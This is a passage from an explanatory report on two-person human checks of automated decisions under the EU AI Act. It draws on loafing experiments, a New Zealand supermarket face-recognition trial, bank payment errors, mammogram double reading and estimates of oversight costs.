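The pair also blocks more true matches, because under the two-person rule either person can refuse. If each wrongly rejects 20% of true matches, and their errors are independent, the pair will reject 36% (1 − 0.8²). A bank couldn't get the same result by telling one clerk to be more suspicious, because an independent second opinion adds information as well as caution. The clerk's d′, which measures how well someone tells right outputs from wrong ones, is about 1.7 in this example. To stop 96% of false matches alone, that clerk would have to reject about 53% of the true ones. The independent pair stops the same share while rejecting 36%, which is as good as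 one person with a d′ of about 2.1.

### Errors that fool both people

Real checks are rarely independent, because some cases are harder than others for everyone. Suppose half of the camera's false matches are so obvious that nobody would confirm them, and the other half show people who look very much like someone on the list. Each checker wrongly confirms 40% of the lookalikes, which is still 20% of all false matches. Both checkers wrongly confirm 16% of the lookalikes (0.4 × 0.4), or 8% of all false matches, which is twice the 4% that the simple formula gives.

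In general, if the two people are equally good and differences in difficulty are the only thing linking their errors,

share that both miss = m² + the variance of the miss rate from case to case

Because a variance can't be negative, a pair's miss rate is always higher than m² when some false matches are harder to spot than others. In the extreme case, 20% of false matches fool everybody and the rest fool nobody, so the fraud officer adds no protection. A strict camera threshold moves the bank towards that extreme, because the false matches that still get through are mostly lookalikes.

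The clerk and the officer also see the same output from the system. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a wrong label raised the share of mismatched faces that people accepted from 19% to 25%, an increase of about a third. If two people saw that label and were otherwise independent, the share that both accepted would rise from 3.6% to 6.3%, an increase of nearly three-quarters.

Backups can fail together in machines too. In June 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet lost all four engines when it flew into volcanic ash. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that the way regulators think about redundancy leads to imperfect predictions of how it works in practice. Unlike engines, people know about each other and may change how hard they work as a result.

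### Trying less because someone else is there

Psychologists call this social loafing. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* cites an experiment in which people watching a computer screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. One explanation is that people put effort into a shared task only to the extent that they expect it to affect the result. A fraud officer who knows that the clerk is careful has some reason to expect that their own effort won't affect the result.

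It is possible to work out how much loafing would cancel the benefit of the second person. If each person's catch rate falls to c, and their checks are otherwise independent, the pair catches 1 − (1 − c)². The pair is no better than one person working alone when

1 − (1 − c)² = 0.8, so c = 1 − √0.2 ≈ 0.55

The advantage therefore disappears once sharing the task cuts each person's catch rate from 80% to 55%, a fall of about 31%. For better checkers, a smaller fall is enough: about 18% for people who catch 95% alone, and about 9% for people who catch 99%. A bank with excellent clerks also has the least to gain from adding a second one.

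### The control-room experiment

Experiments can measure how much less people do. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested 36 people, all but one of them students, in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. For about 48 minutes, participants did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and announced its next action. The system produced 144 diagnoses. To check one fully, a participant had to open two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure. Each diagnosis disappeared after five seconds without a click.

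Some participants did every task alone. The others met a partner and learned that they would share responsibility for the monitoring but do their remaining tasks alone. The researchers told them that only the team's performance would count and that neither partner would see what the other had checked. Movable walls separated the desks.

People who worked alone fully checked 112.28 of the 144 diagnoses on average. People with a partner checked 84.56 each, about 25% fewer, a statistically significant difference. Together, the two members of a pair checked 125.00, but this was not significantly more than one person working alone (p = 0.18, so a gap this large would appear about 18% of the time even if pairs had no real advantage). Cymek and colleagues concluded that social loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person.

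The experiment's averages also allow a more hopeful reading. Solo workers left 31.72 diagnoses unchecked, or 22%. Two equally diligent people working independently would both have skipped the same 4.9% and checked about 137 diagnoses between them. A second person could therefore have added about 25 checks, and the pairs added about 13, roughly half of the possible gain. For people who check 78% of cases alone, the benefit of pairing disappears only if each does about 32% less than when alone, and these participants did 25% less. With so few participants, the experiment could not reliably distinguish half of the gain from none of it.

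The trend over time is more worrying than the average, because a bank employee's shift lasts much longer than the 48 minutes studied. Pairs were clearly ahead for about the first eight minutes. After that, solo workers began to check more and people with partners slightly less, and the pairs' lead almost vanished for most of the remaining time.

The automation never failed during the experiment. The researchers chose this deliberately, to build the trust that people place in very reliable systems, but it meant that they counted checks rather than errors caught, and that no participant found a fault and learned that checking was worthwhile. The ceiling camera could be quite different, because most of its alerts might be false. The participants were also beginners with nothing at stake beyond €15 or some course credit. They could skip a diagnosis without anyone noticing, whereas the bank needs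 an answer from both people before it can act, so a monitor there who skipped the check would have to press "confirm" without looking.

### Crews and individual feedback

Skitka found no benefit from a second person in a simulated flight task. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in crews of two. An automated aid prompted them to respond to events, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges were always right. They still followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, with no measurable difference between individuals and crews. If crew members had made mistakes independently at that rate, and either could have prevented the other's, crews would have followed an average of about 1.8. This appears to be the experiment that Skitka and colleagues (2000) published as *Automation bias and errors*.

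The crews' setup differed greatly from the arrangement in Article 14(5). Only the "pilot" could press the buttons, so the "co-pilot" could advise but had no veto. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Training helped more than adding a second person. Students taught about these errors followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no such effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one.

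Several experiments in Berlin tested directly for loafing. In 2007 Domeinski and colleagues, as summarised by Cymek and colleagues, found that people checked an automated system less when they believed a crewmate was checking it too, and became more likely to miss its failures. However, the solo workers checked so thoroughly that a pair could hardly have done better. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found the same drop in checking in a similar task with 46 participants. A third group in that study also had partners but expected the researchers to track each person's monitoring and tell them how they had done, and these participants loafed less.

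Cymek tested that remedy again in two experiments, published as *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants who shared the task and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and two of them combined did no better than one person working alone. Participants who expected individual feedback performed about as well as solo workers, and pairs of them did better than one person alone. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so these participants did better because they expected someone to look at their own results, not because the feedback taught them how to do the task.

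These effects could be larger at work than in the laboratory. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, researchers who studied people working alongside a robot point out that laboratory participants know they are being watched. They expect motivation to fall much more during long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. This is only a prediction, but those conditions are fairly similar to those in a back office where staff confirm camera alerts.

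In January 2023 the evidence for second checkers looked poor. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) found only nine quantitative studies from outside healthcare, on aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. They concluded that two people did not detect errors better than one in any of these studies. That conclusion is more negative than some of the individual results, since Cymek had reported an advantage for pairs who expected feedback. Nine studies, mostly of only fair quality, are also weak evidence that a second person never helps.

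### Checking one after the other

In most of these experiments, two people monitored the same system at the same time. The clerk and the fraud officer are more likely to check one after the other, and the officer may or may not see the clerk's answer. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews the few studies of this arrangement. In a 1997 study of document checking, people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already checked the document, but not when the first checker was less reliable.

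Cymek and Manzey followed this up in 2022 with two experiments on quality control in a simulated chemical plant. Neither person loafed when the second could not see the first's verdicts. But when the second person could see the verdicts of a very reliable partner, they checked far less and didn't put the saved effort into the other tasks. Pairs still found more defects than people working alone in both experiments.

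The 2024 study removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 blurry images, made to resemble mammograms, for a letter E hidden among noise and similar-looking Fs. Only one image in ten contained this target. In the first experiment, with 60 people in the final sample, nobody saw a partner's results. Solo workers found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%. People in pairs searched for about as long as solo workers, so there was no sign of loafing.

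In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, missing all nine remaining targets, as if the first inspector had become tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. First inspectors may have tried a little harder because they knew a colleague would see their work, although the difference between them and solo workers just missed statistical significance. In the last quarter of the images, pairs found 67% of the targets and solo workers found 36%.

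The table compares these results with those of the control-room experiment. The last column is a calculation of what two solo workers would achieve together if their checks were independent.

| Experiment | One person alone | Each person in a pair | The pair together | Two independent solo workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control room, diagnoses checked | 78% | 59% | 87% | 95% |
| Image search without partner's marks, targets found | 40% | 48% | 71% | 64% |
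| Image search with partner's marks, targets found in last quarter | 36% | 39% | 67% | 59% |

Pairs in the image search did slightly better than the independent calculation, while those in the control room did much worse, probably because the work differed. People in the control room had two other jobs, so a partner gave them an excuse to neglect the monitoring. In the image search, people had no other job and had to go through every image. The search was also hard enough that one person missed most of the targets, leaving many for the second to find. A clerk who confirms camera alerts between serving customers is closer to the control room, while a fraud officer who does nothing else is closer to the image search.

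In the second experiment, Cymek found no clear difference between pairs in the two arrangements, which makes it harder to argue that a check must be blind. But the result may not carry over to the bank. The second inspectors' partner had misled them only by leaving a target unmarked, which is a weak hint that an image is clear. At the bank, the officer would see that the clerk had confirmed the match, and would have to contradict a colleague to stop it. The pair figures are also somewhat artificial, because they combine real first inspectors with second inspectors who had seen a scripted partner's marks.

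Pairs also made more false alarms. In the first experiment, they wrongly marked 3.0 places over the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for solo workers. The equivalent error at the bank is rejecting a true match. Cymek therefore recommends redundancy mainly where one person performs far below the desired level and a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

### Whether more people can make things worse

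After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear plants hurried to hire more guards. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that the extra guards could make the plants less secure. Besides shirking, or social loafing, he described two dangers. In a common-mode error, a single fault defeats all the guards at once, for example when one of them is working for the attackers. Overcompensation means that an organisation takes more risks because it feels protected.

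The bank could overcompensate after adding a second checker. Suppose the second checker cuts the share of false matches that get through from 20% to 4%. The bank then relaxes the camera's threshold to catch more fraudsters, and the camera makes ten times as many false matches. If the two checkers still miss only 4% of them, the bank will wrongly decide against twice as many innocent customers as it did with one checker.

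Sagan also modeled shirking. In a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) explains that the model starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60% effective each and 84% effective together. Three together are 83% effective, five are 56% effective, and six provide no protection.

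Bunn objects that this collapse comes from the assumption, not from data. If each additional guard instead cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, five guards together reach about 92%, and the decline after that is slow. Adding guards could even make each one more effective, since guards in a small force may feel hopelessly outnumbered and run away. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three dangers, but a simulation can't establish how strongly real guards shirk.

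The two sides hardly disagree about whether a second person adds protection. Even in Sagan's version, going from one guard to two raises protection from 75% to 84%. The shirking model is a good argument against having five people confirm each match, but not against having two.

Bunn also mentions that a second person can protect against deliberate wrongdoing. Guards of nuclear weapons work in twos, and in Russia in threes, so that no single traitor can cause a catastrophe. Likewise, a clerk with a grudge against a customer could not get the customer's account frozen by confirming an obviously false match, because the officer, who has no grudge, would also have to agree.

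### Two people comparing faces

The strongest evidence for a second checker comes from face-matching experiments. In *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, Dowsett and Burton (2015) asked students, working alone or in pairs, to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair shared a screen, discussed the photographs and gave a joint answer. The pairs were more accurate. To test whether another person's presence was enough to explain this, the researchers had another group give their answers aloud to an experimenter in the room. These students did no better than those who worked alone.

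A pair could beat the average individual by leaving the decision to its better member. That may be what happened in the second experiment, where pairs were right 93.9% of the time and their better members had scored 90.6% alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. With harder photographs, the better members scored 80.6% alone and the pairs scored 86.7%. This difference was significant, so even the better partner gained from working in a pair. The weaker partners also improved when they later worked alone again, whereas students who did all three rounds alone did not.

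Participants in these experiments discussed each case, whereas the legal duty is to confirm matches separately. But pooling answers can help even if the people never meet. In *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching*, White, Burton and colleagues (2013) had students rate the similarity of two faces from 1 to 7, then averaged the ratings of randomly chosen people. They measured how often a pair of photographs of the same person would get a higher rating than a pair showing different people. This happened 90.7% of the time with one rater, 94.9% with the average of two, and almost always with eight. The students didn't know that anyone would combine their answers, so they had no partner to rely on. The result therefore shows how much information a second person can add without social loafing.

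With plain yes-or-no answers, two people did worse than one. White and colleagues blame the split votes, which they arbitrarily counted as "same person". Under Article 14(5), a split vote would count as "different person", because a match needs both confirmations. This protects innocent customers from false matches much better. The 300 people whose yes-or-no answers the study used wrongly accepted 12% of mismatched faces on average. If two such people judged independently and the bank acted whenever either said yes, it would accept about 23% of mismatched faces. If it acted only when both said yes, it would accept 1.4%, but it would also reject about 15% of matching faces, compared with 8% for one person.

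Part of the gain comes from averaging out a person's own inconsistency. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) reported that when people took the same face-matching test three times, averaging each person's three answers to each question improved their results. In the first experiment, 113 people took all three tests in one sitting. In the second, participants spread the tests over three weeks, but the delay brought no extra benefit. Averaging the answers of different people helped more than averaging one person's. A bank that isn't legally required to use two people could therefore get some of the benefit by showing the clerk the same match again later, but it would get more by asking somebody else, who is likely to make different mistakes.

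The bank could also choose better people, but *Improving face identification with specialist teams* found surprisingly modest gains from selecting people by their test scores, and further gains from combining team members' decisions. The bank can do both by testing candidates and having the best two confirm each match.

### Making the second check count

None of these experiments reproduces the bank's task, in which two people separately judge a match that a system has already proposed. The monitoring experiments involved automation but no faces, and the face experiments involved no suggestion from a machine. The results still suggest what a bank should do if it wants the fraud officer's check to add protection and not just a second name in the log.

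Individual accountability has the best experimental support. Participants in the Berlin experiments made less effort when only the team's result counted, but largely stopped slacking when they expected to hear their own results. The bank could plant test cases among the alerts and tell both people every month how many false matches they had each confirmed. Airports do something similar by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of bags. The test cases would also make false matches more common, and so easier to spot.

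The case for having the officer answer without seeing the clerk's answer is a little weaker, because pairs in the 2024 experiment did well even when the second person could see the first person's marks. The earlier results on quality control and document checking still support hiding the clerk's answer, at least when the clerk is very reliable. The officer has most reason to trust such a clerk, and so will be least ready for the clerk's rare mistakes. Hiding the answer takes little effort, so the bank doesn't need strong evidence to justify it. The clerk and officer should discuss the case only after both have answered.

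The case for giving the two people different information rests more on the arithmetic than on any direct test. If both study the same blurred still of the woman at the door and the same old photograph of Jana Kos, an unlucky camera angle can mislead them both. The bank could show the officer a different frame from the camera and another photograph of Kos. Better still, the officer could check something other than faces. If Kos's card had been used to buy petrol 300 kilometres away ten minutes earlier, that would cast far more doubt on the match than a second look at the woman's face.

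## Two-person checks in shops, banks and clinics

In 2024, supermarkets in New Zealand tested a system much like the bank's ceiling camera, and two employees had to confirm each match before anyone acted on it. Banks and hospitals have used second checkers for far longer. The experience of these organisations shows how such checks work when customers or patients are waiting, although they weren't following the AI Act.

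### The New Zealand supermarket trial

Foodstuffs North Island, the franchisor of more than 300 stores, ran live face recognition in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Cameras compared every customer's face with the store's own watchlist of people who had, for example, assaulted staff or stolen valuable goods there. In the EU this would almost certainly count as remote biometric identification, because customers were scanned just by walking in, without taking any active step.

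The software scored how similar two faces were and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. According to Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future*, a law firm's summary of the official inquiry, two staff members then checked the match themselves before anyone decided how to respond. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes the current procedure, in which staff act only if two authorised people confirm that the faces are "reasonably identical". Two people must also check each new entry on the watchlist.

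That is very close to Article 14(5). The main difference is that the published steps don't require the two people to judge the match separately.

New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner monitored the trial. Its *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports 225,972,004 face scans, including repeat scans of the same people. The scans produced 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches. That is about one alert for every 130,000 scans, and staff in an average store had an alert to check only once every three days.

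About half of the alerts led staff to approach someone, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024), the company's summary of an evaluation by the analytics firm Scarlatti. Scarlatti counted nine people whom staff approached by mistake, about 1% of those approached. Staff asked two of the nine to leave.

The regulator's totals don't show what happened with the other 534 alerts. If all of them were false matches that staff rejected, and the nine mistaken approaches were the only false matches staff accepted, then staff rejected 534 of 543 false matches, or about 98%. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained people rejected only about 80% of the hardest false matches.

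This is the most favourable reading of the figures. Some of the 534 may have been true matches that staff rejected, or alerts that nobody looked at in time. Staff were also unlikely to discover a wrong confirmation unless they approached the customer, who could then object. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* made this point about the early results, since nobody knows how many of the people whom the system flagged but staff left alone were misidentified. Even a reliable figure of 98% would measure the two people's combined performance, not how many false matches the second person stopped after the first had accepted them.

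Poor records make the result even harder to determine. Sagen quotes the inquiry's full report in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group. In up to 13 cases the checking process failed because staff either approached someone before two people had verified the match or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person. In another 104 cases the stores' notes were unclear or incomplete.

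Sagen adds these together to get 117 potential failures. This is an upper limit, because an unclear note doesn't mean a check failed. But in 31 of those cases, staff had definitely approached someone and did not record whether the person was a match, so the company's claim to have been right "over 98% of the time" can't be verified. The claim can't describe the software's alerts, because staff confirmed only 69% of them.

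In some of the 13 failures, fewer than two people checked. A software lock on the alert would have made that much harder.

### The wrong woman in Rotorua

On the evening of 2 April 2024, Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman, went to a supermarket in Rotorua with her teenage son to buy chops. Two employees told her that the store had banned her and she had to leave (Conchie, 2024, *Supermarket facial recognition trial*). They had been looking at a picture on a phone, apparently of a Māori woman in a cap. Solomon gave them three forms of ID, but they continued to question who she was. The argument lasted about ten minutes.

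The company called it "a genuine case of human error". It confirmed that two trained employees must verify a match before staff act on it, and admitted that the team had not been cautious enough. Solomon's ID was much better evidence than the picture, but the employees had already decided by then. Solomon says in Te Ao Māori News' *Woman wrongly trespassed in Foodstuffs facial recognition fail says she'll keep fighting* (2024) that the technology was "worth more than my word and my ID and photo".

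Article 14(5) would not have helped at that stage, because it requires nothing further once two people have confirmed a match. A bank would need its own rule requiring staff to reconsider the match when a customer produces a card.

Julian Benefield, the company's general counsel, blamed all nine mistaken approaches on people, not software, and said that staff had received more training. Solomon replied that they had also been trained before the trial. Benefield's explanation also understates the software's role. If the software flagged an innocent shopper, it made the first mistake and the two employees failed to correct it. Green objected that oversight rules make it easy to shift blame in this way. Some of the nine cases may have had another cause. For example, staff may have approached the wrong customer after a correct alert, which a second look at the photographs would not prevent.

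Foodstuffs raised the threshold for an alert from 90% to 92.5% after two misidentifications. According to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Foodstuffs also improved image quality, alert checking and training, and the inquiry found no further harmful incidents. Nobody can tell which change helped, because Foodstuffs made several at once and there were few incidents to begin with.

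Better images may have mattered most. Sagen reports that the inquiry named the failure to check for low-quality images as one of four causes of a serious misidentification. A blurred watchlist picture can mislead both checkers, even if they look carefully.

The regulator concluded that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act, relying on the two-person check among other safeguards. In *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, Privacy Commissioner Michael Webster explains that the software came from overseas and that its makers had not trained it on New Zealand's population. He could not be sure that it treated Māori and Pacific people fairly. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) therefore requires human checks to reduce the remaining risk of bias.

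That is a lot to expect of the checkers without evidence that they correct the bias. Webster did ask the company to start monitoring how skin tone affects the accuracy of matches and stores' responses to them.

Foodstuffs South Island, a supermarket company, ran a more recent trial of face recognition in three Christchurch stores from October 2025 to January 2026. By its own count, it had 531 confirmed matches and no misidentifications. At the North Island's rate of nine mistaken approaches for 1,208 confirmed matches, it would have had about four. That suggests a real improvement if both companies looked equally hard for mistakes, but the South Island company did not publish how many alerts its staff rejected.

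### Dual control in banks

Banks have long used a second person to check payments. Under dual control, also known as the four-eyes principle, one employee prepares a transaction and another approves it before the money moves. This protects against carelessness and also against theft, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. The approver normally looks for faults in the finished entry instead of preparing the payment again from the customer's instructions, so the check is not blind.

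Citibank went further and required three people for the payments it handled on a large loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest, according to the trial court's decision in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. It sent about $894 million instead. This paid off the whole loan, which was not due until 2023, as Eurofenix's *A Black Swan Event* (2021) explains.

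The error began with the bank's payment software. Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* explains that the software sent every payment out of the bank by default. For this transaction, staff had to override the default to keep the loan's principal inside the bank and send out only the interest. That required changing three fields on the screen, but the trial court found that all three employees wrongly believed changing one was enough.

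The second and third employees therefore added almost no protection. They could have studied the screen carefully and still approved the payment, because the entry matched what they thought it should be. An approver could have caught the mistake by following the software's manual line by line, or by comparing the total about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million that Revlon owed.

Citibank discovered the error the next day. Some lenders returned about $393 million, but others refused to return the remaining $500 million or so. In February 2021 the trial court ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022. According to Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022), the judges noted that the debt wasn't yet due and that such an unusual payment should have alerted the lenders to a mistake.

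In April 2024, a Citigroup employee who meant to credit a customer's account with $280 credited it with $81 trillion, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2025. A second employee, whose job was to check the entry, missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances about 90 minutes after the credit went through. The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left Citigroup.

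The employee had been using a rarely needed backup screen and had to delete fifteen zeros already in the amount field. That explains the employee's mistake better than the checker's. Anyone who read the figure properly would have seen that it was wrong, so the checker probably approved the entry without reading it.

The third employee looked at the bank's balances instead of the payment screen, which made the error much easier to see, and may have been no more careful than the other two. The Revlon approvers had no such advantage because they all examined the same entry with the same misunderstanding.

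According to the *Financial Times*, Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from thirteen the year before. Those figures include only errors that got past the bank's first controls. Judging dual control fairly also requires knowing how many wrong payments the approvers stopped, which Citigroup has not published.

### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening provides much better figures. In many European programmes, two radiologists examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a third radiologist or a panel usually decides if they disagree. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. The second reader alone spotted 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers the centres found.

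With a second reader, the centres called back fewer women for more tests than the first readers alone would have. The first readers would have recalled 4.76% of women. One or both readers picked out 6.19%, but a further opinion on the disagreements reduced the share recalled to 4.08%.

If only one of the two readers in cancer screening suspects cancer, the case stays open until a third person has looked at it, because a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary test. The two-person rule in Article 14(5) exists to protect people from a false match, so one checker's doubt is enough to close the case. A bank could still ask for a third opinion when missing a fraudster would do serious damage, as long as a split vote didn't automatically count as confirmation.

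The 8.9% figure probably doesn't measure the benefit of a second reader exactly, because the first readers knew a colleague would also look and might have found more cancers working alone. The 7,055 cancers also exclude any that both readers missed. The extra cancers that second readers found were more often at an early stage, so not all of them were equally dangerous.

### Replacing one reader with AI

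Radiologists are scarce, so researchers have tested whether software can take over part of the second reader's work. The largest randomised trial is MASAI, in Sweden, with more than 105,000 women. Half had the usual two readers. For the other half, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on high-risk images.

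Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*, reported 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the group screened without AI (5.0 per 1,000). Almost the same share of screened women were recalled but turned out not to have cancer, 1.5% in the AI group and 1.4% in the other. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

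To test whether a screening system misses fewer dangerous cancers, it is better to count the cancers diagnosed between screenings than those found at screening. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the group with two readers. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that the new arrangement was not appreciably worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group with two readers.

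MASAI is strong evidence that a programme doesn't need two people to examine every image. It is weaker evidence against second checks in general, because the software itself acted as a second check and two radiologists still examined the cases it rated riskiest. The trial also tested only one AI product in one country.

A bank could copy this arrangement for loans, though not for remote biometric identification, and add a second person only for the applications that a separate system flags as most doubtful.

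### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient, especially if the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child. The evidence for this is much less encouraging than the evidence on mammograms.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these. The nurses nearly always complied, but in 92.5% of cases the first nurse told the second something that could influence the check, such as the dose she had worked out. Only 1% of the required checks were independent. The researchers found no significant link between double-checking these doses and the number or severity of errors.

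Errors were less likely when a nurse asked a second nurse for help that the rules did not require. Nurses who asked may have been more careful in general. A colleague may also pay more attention to a question from someone who is unsure than to a routine request for a signature. A bank could encourage this by letting its loan overseers call in a colleague whenever they have doubts, without requiring it for every file.

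Experiments suggest that a second nurse can help prevent medication errors. In a 1992 Australian trial, Kruse, Johnson and colleagues found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse gave them and 2.12 when two did. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulated emergency. Single nurses noticed a wrong dose 9% of the time and pairs 33% of the time, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Single nurses noticed a wrong vial 54% of the time, and pairs noticed it every time. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research and found too little good evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors or harm.

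### Comparing the cases

The table compares the four kinds of check by whether the second person worked without seeing the first person's result, how common errors were, and whether anyone measured what the second person added.

| Check | Was the second check blind? | How common were errors? | Did anyone measure the second person's contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket face alerts | Not required | Unknown, but staff did not confirm 31% of alerts | No |
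| Citigroup payments | No | Unknown | No |
| English mammograms | In some centres | Centres found cancer in about 9 women per 1,000 | Yes, 8.9% of the cancers found |
| Nurses' medicines | Almost never | About 3 per 1,000 with one nurse in the 1992 trial | Yes, with mixed results |

Second readers of mammograms have the clearest record. These specialists examine the whole image themselves, even where they can see a colleague's opinion. The nurses in the children's hospital mostly heard the answer before checking, and the Citigroup checkers had a colleague's finished work in front of them. This fits the laboratory finding that people may check less when they can see a reliable partner's verdict, but it doesn't prove that not knowing the first answer made the difference. The checkers' roles could also matter, because a radiologist's main job is to look for cancer, whereas a nurse who checks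 a colleague's syringe has interrupted another task.

A second check can be useful even when the problem it looks for is rare. Cancers are rare in screening, yet second readers still find hundreds that the first readers missed. But these radiologists have long training and regularly learn which women turned out to have cancer. Supermarket staff who see one alert every three days get far less practice.

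The most famous cases make second checks look worse than they are, because newspapers report an $81 trillion mistake but not the extra zero that an approver catches. Citigroup's errors show that two or three people can all miss something enormous, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

The supermarket figures may instead undercount mistakes. Solomon's case became public because staff confronted her and she complained. If two employees wrongly identified a customer but only watched from a distance, neither the customer nor the people counting mistakes would have known.

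A bank could avoid this gap by recording each checker's verdict separately and reviewing a sample of confirmed matches even when nobody complains. After a few hundred alerts, it would know how often the second person rejected a false match that the first had accepted. The published results of the supermarket trial, which scanned faces almost 226 million times, do not include this figure.

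## What human oversight costs

Stores in the New Zealand trial had about one alert every three days. If two people each spent three minutes on an alert, checking would take six minutes of staff time every three days. At that rate, a bank branch whose ceiling camera recognised 400 customers a day would need 40 hours of checking a day. Both cases use the same two-person check, so the staff time depends mostly on what the organisation uses the camera for.

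### The kinds of cost

| Cost | Who bears it first | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Building the controls | Provider | Each new system or redesign |
| Training overseers | Bank | Number of overseers, staff turnover |
| Staff time | Bank | Number of checks, minutes per check |
| Delay | Customer | Number of people who wait for a check |
| Correct results wrongly overruled | Bank or customer | Number of correct results that people review |
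| Services never launched | People who would have used them | Number of firms that give up |

The provider pays to build the screens, alerts and stop buttons, but the European Commission pointed out in its 2021 impact assessment of the draft Act that developers eventually pass such costs on to users. The bank therefore pays for most of the first three items.

Human checks take up customers' time. If the 400 customers each waited three minutes while two employees checked their faces simultaneously, they would lose a total of 20 hours a day. If the second employee started only after the first had finished, they would lose 40 hours.

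Wrongly overruled results are easier to overlook. In the yes-or-no face-matching data described earlier, a second checker would have raised the share of matching faces rejected from about 8% to about 15%. If a listed fraudster visits the branch once a month, a second check would lead the bank to reject about two correct matches a year instead of one. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation before the draft Act similarly objected that human intervention could make accurate outputs worse. They also warned that it could be harmful where speed matters, as in high-frequency trading.

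Losses from services that never launch are the hardest to quantify. Garicano tells a second-hand story about a government department that built a chatbot to search its own archives, then lost it after its lawyers said it would break the rules and was best shut off. He names neither the country nor the rule. A tool for searching archives doesn't obviously belong in Annex III, so the lawyers may have been too cautious or had another law in mind.

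### The Commission's estimate

The Commission's figure for human oversight was €7,764 per AI system. It came from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote. They added up three amounts:

- €6,400 a year for a tenth of an experienced data scientist's working time
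- €500 for extra software
- €864 for 27 hours of administrative work on hiring, software and training, at €32 an hour

The researchers assumed these amounts rather than measuring them. They said they didn't know how many existing systems lacked adequate oversight, what oversight would count as meaningful, or whether providers would have to redesign their systems. They didn't distinguish between companies that develop AI and companies that use it. Businesses told them that €32 an hour was too low, but the researchers kept it as an EU average.

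The estimate also doesn't account for how much work a system does. At €32 an hour, €6,400 pays for 200 hours a year. For the AI loan teller described earlier, that is 72 seconds per application if it handles 40 a day on 250 working days, and less than one second if it handles 4,000 a day.

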